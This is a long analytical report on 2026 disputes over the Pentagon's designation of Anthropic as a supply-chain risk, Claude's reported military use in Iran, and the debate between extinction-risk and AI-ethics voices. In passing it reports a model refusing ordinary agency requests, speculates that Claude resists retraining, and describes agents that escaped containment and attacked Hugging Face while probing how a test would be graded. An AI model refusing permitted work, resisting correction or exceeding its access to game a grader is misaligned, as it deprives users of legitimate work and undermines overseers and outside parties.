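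The formal designation, dated 3 March, was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. Government lawyers told the court that defence contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Anthropic sued anyway. It feared losing billions of dollars in revenue because customers might avoid a supplier the government had called a security risk.

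| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocks the government's measures |
| 8 April | A federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declines to suspend a parallel designation under a second law |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on almost every claim |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon by two votes to one |
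| 13 October | Anthropic asks all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

Meanwhile the Pentagon was replacing Claude. In September its technology chief confirmed that 90 percent of the classified AI work had moved elsewhere, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026). In October the South Korean news site iNews24, citing the BBC, reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude (Jeong, 2026). The Pentagon had hoped to finish the switch by the end of August, but it took longer because so many of its systems contained the model.

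As of 20 November, the D.C. Circuit had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take it, because the court had overturned panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Claude and the strikes on Iran

The dispute coincided with an American bombing campaign in Iran. On 13 March four human rights and technology justice groups filed a brief in Anthropic's California case, supporting neither side. They said that the military was using Claude in the campaign and that it was "already assisting" war crimes (Abolitionist Law Center, *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court*, 2026). They also cited an estimate that the bombing had killed more than 1,200 civilians.

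The estimate covers the whole campaign. It doesn't show how many of those people died in strikes that Claude helped to plan, or whether Claude made a mistake in any of them. Other accounts support parts of the claim. Jeong reported that Claude sorted and analysed information within the Maven Smart System, a military data platform run by Palantir. Strover (2026), in *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics*, wrote that the military had used some of Anthropic's tools in the conflict. Barak mentioned reports of AI helping people select targets in Iran but didn't name a model.

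Based on these accounts, Claude likely contributed to the campaign, but its exact role is unclear. Summarising intercepted messages is different from ranking buildings to bomb, although an error in a summary can also lead to a wrong strike.

Anthropic didn't object to the use of its models in combat. In a statement on 5 March, Amodei did not mention Iran but promised to keep supplying the models at nominal cost so that troops would not lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations". The two limits would have allowed the use that the four groups described, as long as a human approved each attack.

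### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The law before Judge Lin concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. The law before the D.C. Circuit is easier to apply to an American company with no hostile purpose, because it covers "any person" who might sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it.

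Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition she had to apply, and that the government had illegally punished it for criticising official policy. Some of her best evidence is an email to Amodei from Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the risk memo. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote about their contract: "I think we are very close here." Other agencies were soon working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity. Lin thought the government was unlikely to have negotiated or worked with Anthropic if it had really feared sabotage.

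The D.C. Circuit's majority disagreed. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI regulation. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, with no bad motive required. Under this definition, it mattered only "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*".

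Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law for "nefarious actors" who use deception, and she warned that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considered unreasonable. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, agreed with her, and its members would benefit from the narrower definition. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's petition, in which the company similarly argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

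The evidence on motive is mixed. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal and made the threat conditional on the contract term, which supports the majority. But the Pentagon complained in its risk memo that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which supports Lin. The refusal probably started the conflict, and the publicity probably made the punishment harsher.

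### The Pentagon's case

A military has good reason to avoid a supplier that might interfere with its operations. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a set of values, and Katsas noted that its restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of the model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but an officer in the middle of an operation can't wait for a fix.

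Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried at the May hearing that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and has defended Anthropic, unintentionally gave this worry some support when he speculated that Claude resists retraining for evil uses and that Anthropic would need a lot of work to overcome this. Many people would find that resistance reassuring, but military leaders would want to know who decides which uses are evil.

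The Pentagon also suspected that Anthropic wanted a say in operations. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told officials at a December meeting to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. An Anthropic executive had also asked a software supplier about the use of Claude in a particular military operation. Katsas wrote that the disagreement over this operation left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. But according to Lin's order, Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

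The charge of sabotage was much weaker. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. Anthropic showed that it can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it. Its lawyers eventually conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

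That concession matters because OpenAI's and Google's models are unpredictable too. The Pentagon's arguments justify choosing another supplier, which Lin, Alexander and Amodei all said it was free to do, but they give much less support to a designation meant for saboteurs. Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

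### Coercion, precedent and concentrated power

Before the deadline expired, Alexander set out the most common catastrophic-risk reading in Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*. The Pentagon had signed the original contract with the limits in it, so the Pentagon was the side that wanted to change the terms. It could have cancelled the contract and hired a competitor, but instead it threatened an American company with a measure designed for foreign spies. If that worked, he argued, any administration could destroy any company it disliked, and other companies would be afraid to work with the government.

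Alexander worried more about surveillance than about autonomous weapons, which he expects to arrive eventually. He didn't think a promise to use Claude lawfully was enough, because the work would probably be so classified that Anthropic couldn't mention an illegal order, let alone challenge it. But the same secrecy would weaken Anthropic's own limits, because a company that can't see how the military uses its model is unlikely to discover a breach. Alexander admitted that Anthropic would also struggle to sue over one.

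The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, also prominent in the catastrophic-risk community, treated the designation as an attack on the rule of law. In *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, he argued that Anthropic had only used "the right to say 'no'". He expected the formal designation to do little direct damage, since government work was a tiny share of the company's revenue, but he worried that officials would informally pressure its customers.

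Mowshowitz also answered people who thought Anthropic's own warnings justified the government's response. They argued that a company claiming to be building something as powerful as a nuclear weapon should expect the state to take control. He replied that neither Hegseth nor the White House believed AI was that dangerous. If a company really is close to building such a system, he wrote, the sensible response is to stop the company, not to remove the system's restrictions.

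Barak explained why surveillance could be a catastrophic risk. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to spy on everyone else. In East Germany, about one percent of the population served as informants, besides the full-time secret police. Any of those people might leak a secret or refuse an order, but AI agents might do neither. If a government replaced its tax inspectors with AI and ordered audits of its political opponents, each agent would see one file and might be unable to detect that the person had been chosen for political reasons. Barak wanted AI companies to measure and report this danger as they do the risk of biological weapons.

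Surveillance and unaccountable power have long been central topics in AI ethics. Barak came to these topics by asking how AI could end democracy, while ethics researchers usually start with people already under government surveillance.

### Hypocrisy, naivety and democracy

Anthropic's supporters faced three charges of their own, which Wiblin (2026), the host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, tried to answer in March.

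People in AI safety were accused of hypocrisy because they had spent years asking for government control of AI and now objected to it. Wiblin replied that it matters what a government does with its control. Someone can want a fire chief to have the power to close streets and still object when the chief closes them to collect bribes. This reply answers the charge, because laws about how companies train dangerous models have little to do with forcing one company to drop its limits on surveillance.

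The technology analyst Ben Thompson had argued that Anthropic should have expected the government's response, because a state will never tolerate a private company with power to rival its own. Wiblin accepted that powerful governments often behave this way but denied that this makes it right. He also pointed out that the government wasn't acting as if it feared the technology, since it had singled out Anthropic and was offering contracts to its competitors.

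Wiblin left open whether resistance would succeed, and the result so far is mixed. Anthropic won in California, but it lost in Washington and lost the Pentagon as a customer. It has survived, and other parts of the government kept working with it on Mythos.

**Undemocratic conduct.** Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He noted that even a simple rule against targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian. Wiblin agreed that this might be a reason for the Pentagon to find another supplier, but he denied that democracy requires a company to do whatever the government asks. He cited a poll in which nearly twice as many Americans supported such restrictions by AI companies as opposed them.

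The poll is the weakest part of his answer, because it shows that many Americans like the idea of limits but not that they want Anthropic to write them. Luckey's question about who should make the rules is still a good one even if the Pentagon behaved badly, and some ethics writers asked it too.

A commenter replying to Wiblin on the EA Forum raised a different problem. They said they knew nobody in the community who had sided with the government, but had seen many people become "increasingly uncritical supporters of Anthropic" because the government was so obviously in the wrong.

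### Anthropic's weakened safety commitment

The Center for AI Safety criticised the designation in its newsletter, but it also reported there that Anthropic had removed a commitment never to release catastrophically harmful AI. According to the center, Anthropic's main justification was that other companies would carry on regardless, so a company with stricter rules would fall behind without making the world much safer. The center called this a race to the bottom, in which each weakened promise speeds up development and gives competitors a reason to weaken theirs.

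This complicates one of Alexander's arguments. He had written that if Amodei could show "a spine" in any situation, he would trust Amodei's judgement more in others. But Anthropic held firm against the Pentagon at around the time it gave way to competitive pressure. A company's willingness to refuse a customer doesn't predict whether it will slow down while rivals catch up.

According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Don't bet that the Pentagon*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders suspected a commercial motive, because they thought the refusal let Anthropic present itself as "the moral and trustworthy AI provider". The refusal may have helped Anthropic's image, but that is unlikely to be the whole motive. When Amodei refused, Hegseth had already threatened measures that could have cost the company far more than a $200 million contract.

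### Khlaaf's argument about target selection

Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, thought that the whole argument about the two limits missed the point. She called them "safety theater" because they accepted the use of generative AI to recommend targets. Her case runs roughly as follows:

1. Generative models make things up, and they cope badly with situations unlike those in their training data. War is full of such situations.
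2. Anthropic admits that its models are too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons.
3. The main difference between such a weapon and a decision-support system, which proposes targets for a human to approve, is the human.
4. That human is likely to suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it properly.
5. So a model that is too unreliable for the autonomous weapon is also too unreliable to recommend targets.

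Amodei's position depends on the human making a real difference. The four groups that filed the brief supporting neither side agree with Khlaaf that the human often doesn't. They say AI can cut the time needed to identify, track and attack a person from days or weeks to seconds, which makes human decisions "little more than rubber stamps".

Simple arithmetic shows what the disagreement depends on:

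*wrong targets approved = targets proposed × error rate × (1 − share of errors that reviewers catch)*

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Situation | Targets proposed | Error rate | Errors caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 1,000 | 10% | 90% | 10 |
| Hurried review | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 80 |
| Fully autonomous weapon | 1,000 | 10% | 0% | 100 |
| Careful review, worse model | 1,000 | 50% | 90% | 50 |
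| Hurried review, worse model | 1,000 | 50% | 20% | 400 |

The system that only recommends targets is nearly as dangerous as the autonomous weapon when its reviewer is hurried, as Khlaaf argues, but it makes a tenth as many mistakes when the reviewer is careful. Her conclusion therefore depends on reviewers catching very few errors as well as on Anthropic's admission. Neither she nor Amodei gives a figure for how many errors reviewers catch.

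The military could measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting false targets, such as a school labelled as a barracks, in a training exercise and counting how many are rejected under realistic time pressure. Khlaaf's argument would be much weaker if reviewers caught nearly all the false targets. If they caught few, Anthropic would have trouble explaining why it bans one use and permits the other.

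The number of targets also matters. Suppose analysts working by hand propose 100 targets, 10 percent of which are wrong, and reviewers catch half of the errors. The reviewers will approve 5 wrong targets. If AI helps the analysts propose 1,000 targets and both rates stay the same, the reviewers will approve 50 wrong targets. But AI could also reduce the error rate, so a fair test would compare analysts' results with and without it.

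### What "50 percent accuracy" means

Khlaaf wrote that generative AI systems fabricate outputs "often at a rate of 50% accuracy". In her short statement, she didn't specify which models or tasks this figure describes, so it is hard to check. Readers also can't safely assume that half the targets such a system recommends would be wrong.

A figure of 50 percent could mean that a model gets half of all factual questions wrong, or that it guesses, instead of admitting that it doesn't know, on half of the questions it fails to answer correctly.

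Suppose a model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 15 of the other 30 and declines to answer the rest. The first measure would be 15 percent and the second 50 percent.

Neither measure should be used in the formula for wrong targets, because answering factual questions is different from identifying a building or a person from incomplete intelligence. A good score wouldn't refute Khlaaf's point about unfamiliar situations, since a model that does well on a standard test might still do badly in the confusion of war. Her main argument doesn't depend on the 50 percent figure, because even a 10 percent error rate is dangerous if nobody checks for errors properly.

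### Whom the limits protect

Anthropic's limit on surveillance protects only Americans. The four groups pointed out that it would allow mass surveillance of non-citizens living in the United States, and Amodei said he supported lawful foreign intelligence work. The limit on weapons protects foreigners, since they are the most likely targets, but only from attacks that no human approves.

Barak defended giving priority to the dangers of domestic surveillance because a government has unique power over its own people. It can tax, arrest and prosecute them, and it can use what it learns to stay in office. This is a good reason to fear domestic surveillance more, but it applies to immigrants as well as citizens. It also doesn't address the danger to people abroad whose own governments can't protect them from American bombs.

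Some catastrophic-risk readers made the same objection. A commenter on Barak's post was already unhappy that Anthropic accepted the surveillance of foreigners, and was appalled that an alignment researcher would stay at a company whose work helped the government wage war. The commenter wrote that aligning AI with its owners only makes powerful people more powerful, and added that "we used to disdain folks like Timnit" but that Gebru had been "vindicated 100%". Others disagreed, arguing that making AI do what its operators want is a separate problem from deciding who the operators should be. The dispute led at least this commenter to adopt a central argument of AI ethics, though one comment can't show that the community changed its mind.

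Strover, who studies communication at the University of Texas, objected to treating Anthropic as the hero. She wrote that mass surveillance is already routine in the United States. About 77 percent of police departments in cities with more than a million people use software to predict crime, and immigration officers use facial recognition. Both practices could continue whatever Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon says. She wanted the public to set the terms, not a company or a government department.

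Human Rights Watch wanted governments to negotiate a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. It reported that a Pentagon memo in January had apparently dropped a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If so, the Pentagon was relaxing its own rules while removing its suppliers' limits. The organisation also warned that biased systems could disproportionately harm women, people of colour and people with disabilities.

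### Reading the contract and the use together

Much of the catastrophic-risk commentary was about what the government could force Anthropic to sign, while the ethics commentary was more about what the military was doing with Claude. The Center for AI Safety's article on the dispute, for example, didn't mention Iran. The next table compares the limits with reported uses of Claude.

| Use | Anthropic's two limits | Reported use or means of checking |
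|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis and operational planning | Allowed | Anthropic says the military used Claude extensively for both |
| Recommending targets for a human to approve | Allowed | Four groups say Claude assisted the bombing of Iran; its exact role is unclear |
| Choosing and attacking targets without a human | Prohibited | Anthropic could not see whether the military complied |
| Mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibited | Anthropic could not see whether the military complied |
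| Mass surveillance of non-citizens | Allowed, according to the four groups | Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude |

Anthropic had agreed to help with decisions about killing as long as a person made the final choice, though it had no way of knowing how carefully that person considered it. The deaths that the ethics side described came from this use, which the contract allowed, but the fiercest public argument was about two uses that it prohibited. A reader who followed only the legal fight could easily think, wrongly, that Anthropic had kept Claude away from decisions about killing.

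The ethics reading also has a gap, because the stricter limits that Khlaaf's argument implies are unlikely to get into a contract unless suppliers can safely refuse the Pentagon. Khlaaf wanted less attention paid to companies' limits, but a supplier that accepted her argument would want a clause against using its systems to recommend targets, and so would have to refuse even more than Anthropic did. On Henderson's reading of the September ruling, a company that openly enforced such a clause could also become a supply-chain risk.

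Legislation could deal with several of these problems. If Congress wrote the limits, they would apply to OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic, which would address Luckey's complaint that executives were regulating the military. Congress could also protect non-citizens and require commanders to test how many errors their reviewers catch. Any such law would need inspectors with access to classified records, because the companies can't see what the military does with their models. Strover notes that Congress has made little progress on proposals to restrict AI.

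## September to December 2026: a researcher's extinction warning and the reply from AI ethics

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic, and warned that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Within days his posts on X had reached more than 100 million people. AI ethics researchers replied with a sharper version of the distraction argument, saying that talk of extinction advertises AI companies' products, helps the companies escape liability and write their own rules, and hides how unreliable the products are.

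### Coxon's warning and the people who backed it

Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, for about three years, nearly all of them at OpenAI. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) quotes his post: "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought many people at OpenAI had not understood what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they felt they had to get there first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

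In *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, Kanchwala (2026) reports that the researcher expected "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and that could acquire real power and resources. To prevent a catastrophe, he suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also wanted the industry to coordinate, and argued that companies should not settle safety questions in private.

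To leave Anthropic, Coxon gave up shares that would have vested two months later, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* for Axios. That removes one motive for exaggeration, because he no longer gains if investors think Anthropic's technology is powerful. But he had been at the company for only about four months, or two if TechSpot's dates are right, so he had little time to learn how it makes decisions.

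Several better-placed people agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He considered the risk from current models low but said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligent system. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that senior staff at AI developers were generally more worried than junior staff. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) also quotes Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI standards centre, who saw a meaningful risk.

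Colleagues are good witnesses to what insiders believe, and they support Coxon's account of it. Their agreement adds less support to the prediction itself, because they have seen much the same evidence and many have discussed it with each other for years. The pattern Marks noticed could mean that people worry more as they learn more, or that companies founded by worried people promote others who share the worry.

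### The response in Washington

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the dispute over Anthropic's military contract, dismissed the warning two days later as part of a "doom loop". He said that the free market, industry cooperation and contact with the government could reduce any harm, according to *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal. President Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

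Other politicians took the warning seriously. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) cites polling by Blue Rose Research that found AI had gained more importance for the public in a week than in the previous year, and reports that many lawmakers began calling for regulation. Before Coxon resigned, more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of AI companies had already asked the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace" AI development, as Democracy Now! reported.

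On 29 September, three weeks after the posts, Trump and technology executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) lists Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Greg Brockman among the signatories.

### The reply from AI ethics

Timnit Gebru told WIRED, in an interview published on 11 September, that such talk was "meant to distract us". She continued the argument in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), accusing Musk, Altman and Amodei of marketing their systems as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing the systems' faults. Her fullest answers are in 澎湃新闻's *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026), an October interview with the Chinese news site The Paper.

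Emily Bender, Alex Hanna and the journalist Decca Muldowney (2026) wrote *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* for readers frightened by the news. They put "whistleblower" in quotation marks and regretted that policymakers "who should know better" were adopting a story that served large technology companies. In the Intercept, Lennard's *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) objected to a choice between apocalypse and redemption that left out data centres and the use of AI in war.

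Gebru told The Paper that she gives no credence to anything people say after leaving these companies. She said researchers should publish their claims with data and code so that others can check them. That standard is reasonable for a forecast but too strict for testimony about what goes on inside a company. Nobody could have peer-reviewed her own account of how Google handled *Stochastic Parrots*, and after Google forced her out, she called for legal protection for researchers who speak up. Coxon's statement about what his colleagues believe is also testimony of this kind, though his forecast is not.

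### Does talk of extinction sell AI?

Gebru thinks the companies claim that superintelligence might either destroy humanity or cure diseases and solve climate change, depending on who controls it. In her view, a company that warns about its own technology is therefore praising the product and presenting itself as the right owner. American companies often present China as the wrong one. Bender and Hanna made a related point in *The AI Con*, calling people who fear AI and people who promote it "two sides of the same coin" because both assume that powerful, autonomous AI is coming.

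The critics' argument holds even if executives are sincere, because a sincere belief can still be good for business. Gebru calls the belief almost a secular religion, and Bender and colleagues write that a subculture in the industry "fervently believes" it is building a machine god. In *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru recalls asking Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change. He answered that climate change would not kill every single human and AI could. He had little to sell at that date, which suggests the fear came before the sales pitch.

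It is harder to establish whether such warnings have been good for business. Coxon accused his employer of gambling with people's lives, and Hubinger admitted that the company had no plan for the danger it was approaching. An investor might take this to mean that the product is extraordinarily powerful, but a bank choosing a supplier might decide that the company is reckless. If such warnings reliably sold AI, we would also expect more companies to use them, but the heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia have mostly played the danger down. Advocates of the marketing claim would need to show that such warnings attract customers or money that a company would not otherwise have gained.

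### The campaign against safety advocates

Some of the industry's allies have attacked the people who issue these warnings. Johnston, writing in the newsletter Model Republic, used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets, and sorted those from dozens of accounts into nine lines of attack. The accounts called effective altruism a "doomer cult", linked AI safety to the "woke left", attacked METR, and argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine lines of attack became much more frequent after Coxon resigned.

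Many of the busiest accounts belonged to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups tied to the industry, such as Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism".

Johnston searched for attacks on safety advocates, so his collection can't show what share of the debate they made up. A post with more than 170 million views could also draw a burst of criticism without any coordination. He reports that some prominent accounts, including a few on the left, had no known links to the industry, and he acknowledges that well-funded groups also promote concern about AI risk. His evidence is stronger on who was posting than on whether anyone organised it.

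Even so, it is some evidence against the claim that "the industry" wants people to talk about extinction. An investor in many AI start-ups has reason to fear rules of any kind, while Anthropic and OpenAI might benefit from rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. Gebru's argument could therefore be right about these two companies but not about the firms that want no rules.

The campaign also uses some of Gebru's arguments. She doubts METR's independence and wants courts to apply existing law. She calls the companies' warnings a bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency meant to regulate it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, makes the same charge, according to a broadcast on the public television station TPT. Sacks's allies use it to oppose new regulation, while Gebru complains that there is no real regulation.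 An argument isn't wrong because lobbyists repeat it, but a legislator who hears only the shared charge could conclude that Gebru and Sacks both want government to stay out.

### Liability and voluntary standards

Gebru told The Paper that talk of runaway AI serves more to avoid accountability than to market AI, citing the attack on Hugging Face as an example. Like Heidy Khlaaf, she blames the attack on poor security, and she objects that people discussed an escaped superintelligence instead of OpenAI's incompetence. The AI researcher David Krueger drew a different lesson, telling Democracy Now! that such breakouts are "what we should expect to happen" when developers understand so little about what they build.

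Gebru's claim is plausible as a description of news coverage. In court, however, warnings of extinction could hurt the companies. OpenAI has defended itself over Adam Raine's death by calling his use of ChatGPT "unforeseeable", and a company whose own staff keep predicting disaster will find that harder to argue. Eight states already complain about "rogue" agents in their suit against OpenAI. An extinction warning is weak evidence about whether a chatbot is safe for a teenager, so plaintiffs' lawyers may find such quotations useful only in cases about harm involving agents, hacking or loss of control.

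Her charge that the companies want to write their own rules has better support, because the standards the executives signed are voluntary. She called the White House ceremony a performance. She argued that the United States already had ways to hold companies liable, and that Trump had given the companies the privilege of policing themselves.

Gebru had predicted this result, but its cause is less certain. Trump thought the fears were a hoax and Michael trusted the free market, so neither had to be frightened into choosing voluntary standards. Many of the people raising the alarm wanted much stricter rules. A better test would be to compare the companies' public warnings with the bills they support and oppose in private. If a company asked for binding rules in an interview and lobbied against them in Congress, that would be strong evidence for Gebru's view.

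### Anthropic's stock market listing and its training delay

Gebru told The Paper that OpenAI and Anthropic were not ready to go public and were using talk of danger as a pretext for delay. In the podcast Duran published on 5 November, she said the companies had been "amping up this rhetoric" ahead of their listings and were now using it "as an excuse not to IPO". Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November.

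For Anthropic, at least, the postponement she described was short or never happened. The listing also exposed an existing weakness in her explanation. If alarm serves a company whether or not it lists, neither outcome is evidence that the alarm was a tactic.

Bender made a more modest argument on the day of the listing, in KIRO 7's *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026). She worried that companies could use the new capital to influence officials and turn their attention to hypothetical dangers. She wanted regulators to hear from people who live near data centres or have lost their jobs to software. Someone could check her concern about corporate influence against lobbying records over the next few years.

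A catastrophic-risk reader has a different reason to dislike the listing. Coxon told Mills that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", and public shareholders add to that pressure. Unlike Bender, who worries about what Anthropic might buy with the money, Coxon worries about what it might have to do to earn it. Both worries are reasons for someone outside the company to have the power to block its decisions.

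Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The listing had already taken place, so the delay can't have been a pretext for avoiding it. A newly listed company also takes some risk by holding back its main product, though the delay might still be a cheap way to get publicity.

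Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who take the danger of superhuman AI very seriously, were not much impressed by the six-week training delay. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), they estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks, because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

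Gebru's October interview suggests how she would judge such a delay. She favours allowing enough time for proper testing, but asks whether companies that build giant models mean the same thing by "slowing down" as she does. A company that waits six weeks and then trains the same kind of model has not changed direction. Her standard and the forecasters' lead to much the same verdict, but the forecasters would measure success by the time gained before a dangerous system exists, while Gebru would look at what Anthropic does differently afterwards.

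### Are the systems too unreliable to fear?

Gebru still considers large language models to be stochastic parrots. She told The Paper that developers have added a great deal to the basic model since GPT-3, but that it still doesn't understand what it produces. Even when one answer is true, nobody can count on the next one being true.

Gebru's interviewer had raised an American press report about a US military patrol that was preparing to board an ordinary merchant ship at sea because an AI system had wrongly identified it as carrying nuclear material. An officer stopped the boarding after noticing that the intelligence was AI-generated and wrong. Gebru said two countries had nearly gone to war over something a chatbot made up, which goes further than the account she was given. But boarding a foreign ship on false intelligence could start a conflict, and the incident is a good example of people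 trusting an AI system too much.

The parrot comparison is now a poor guide to what AI can do. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, more than 160 years after Bernhard Riemann proposed it. In the same month, a committee of outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (Dan Kagan-Kans, *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, 2026). A LessWrong analysis, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. No training text contained the answers to these problems, so the models could not have been repeating them.

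It has held up better as a warning about trust. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, gave wrong answers to 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly, instead of declining to answer. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) that 14 percent of the answers seven chatbots gave in October about how to vote were wrong or out of date.

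These findings are compatible because the same model can be excellent at tasks where its errors do no harm and still be dangerous elsewhere. A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, so a system may fail a thousand times and still produce a valid one. Nobody checks the answer a voter gets about where to post a ballot, and the officer on the patrol caught the mistake only just in time.

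Someone who fears extinction can take some comfort from the unreliability of AI agents, because it would make a long hostile plan harder to carry out. If an agent completed each step of a 50-step plan correctly 90 percent of the time, it would finish the whole plan only about once in 200 attempts. But if a thousand agents tried independently, about five would succeed. Real attempts would share the same weaknesses, and the early failures would probably alert people, so the true number could be much lower. Poor reliability protects us mainly if somebody notices the failures and acts on them. OpenAI missed several chances to do that before its agents reached Hugging Face.

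The newsletter quotes a passage from *The AI Con* in which Bender and Hanna call the evidence for the catastrophe scenarios thin, or "even nonexistent". "Nonexistent" was a strong claim in 2025 and is hard to defend after 700 agents joined an attack on an outside company. It is still arguable that the evidence is thin, because the agents were trying to find out how a test would be graded, and skill at breaking into servers or proving theorems is not evidence that a system seeks power.

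### Turner, Piper and the list of real harms

The AI researcher Alex Turner says he left Google DeepMind over autonomous weapons, yet he ranks extinction as the greater danger. His case fits poorly with the distraction argument, because worrying about a future catastrophe did not stop him from giving up his job over a present problem. Gebru has accused AI executives of sounding the alarm while working with the US military, a charge that clearly doesn't apply to Turner. One resignation can't show how foundations spend their money or how legislatures spend their time, but it agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that reading about extinction didn't consistently reduce people's concern about immediate harms.

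The journalist Kelsey Piper also objected that the list of "real problems" has itself shifted towards agents and weapons, which safety advocates were warning about when critics still considered them imaginary. A rough check of her claim is possible using lists that critics of extinction talk have given, or that introduced their interviews. Such lists appear in a 2023 essay in Scientific American and in the introduction to Democracy Now!'s August 2026 interview with Gebru, *Deep Unlearning* (2026).

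| Where and when | Harms named |
|---|---|
| Scientific American, 2023 | Wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, discrimination, hate speech, wage theft |
| Democracy Now!, August 2026 | Social bias and inequality |
| Lennard, September 2026 | Data centres, AI in war |
| The Paper, October 2026 | Data centres and water use, faulty models in high-risk settings, use of artists' work without permission, harm to children |
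| KIRO 7, November 2026 | Damage to the environment, labour, education and health care |

Piper is right about weapons. Lennard names them, and Gebru's example of a faulty model was a military one. Agents are not on any of the lists, though Gebru discusses them at length as a case of careless security. The clearest additions since the 2023 essay are data centres and children, though the first is an old concern, since *Stochastic Parrots* opened with the environmental cost of training. Discrimination also remains a concern. Five lists from different occasions can't establish a trend, but they suggest that the ethics agenda has mostly gained new concerns rather than replaced old ones.

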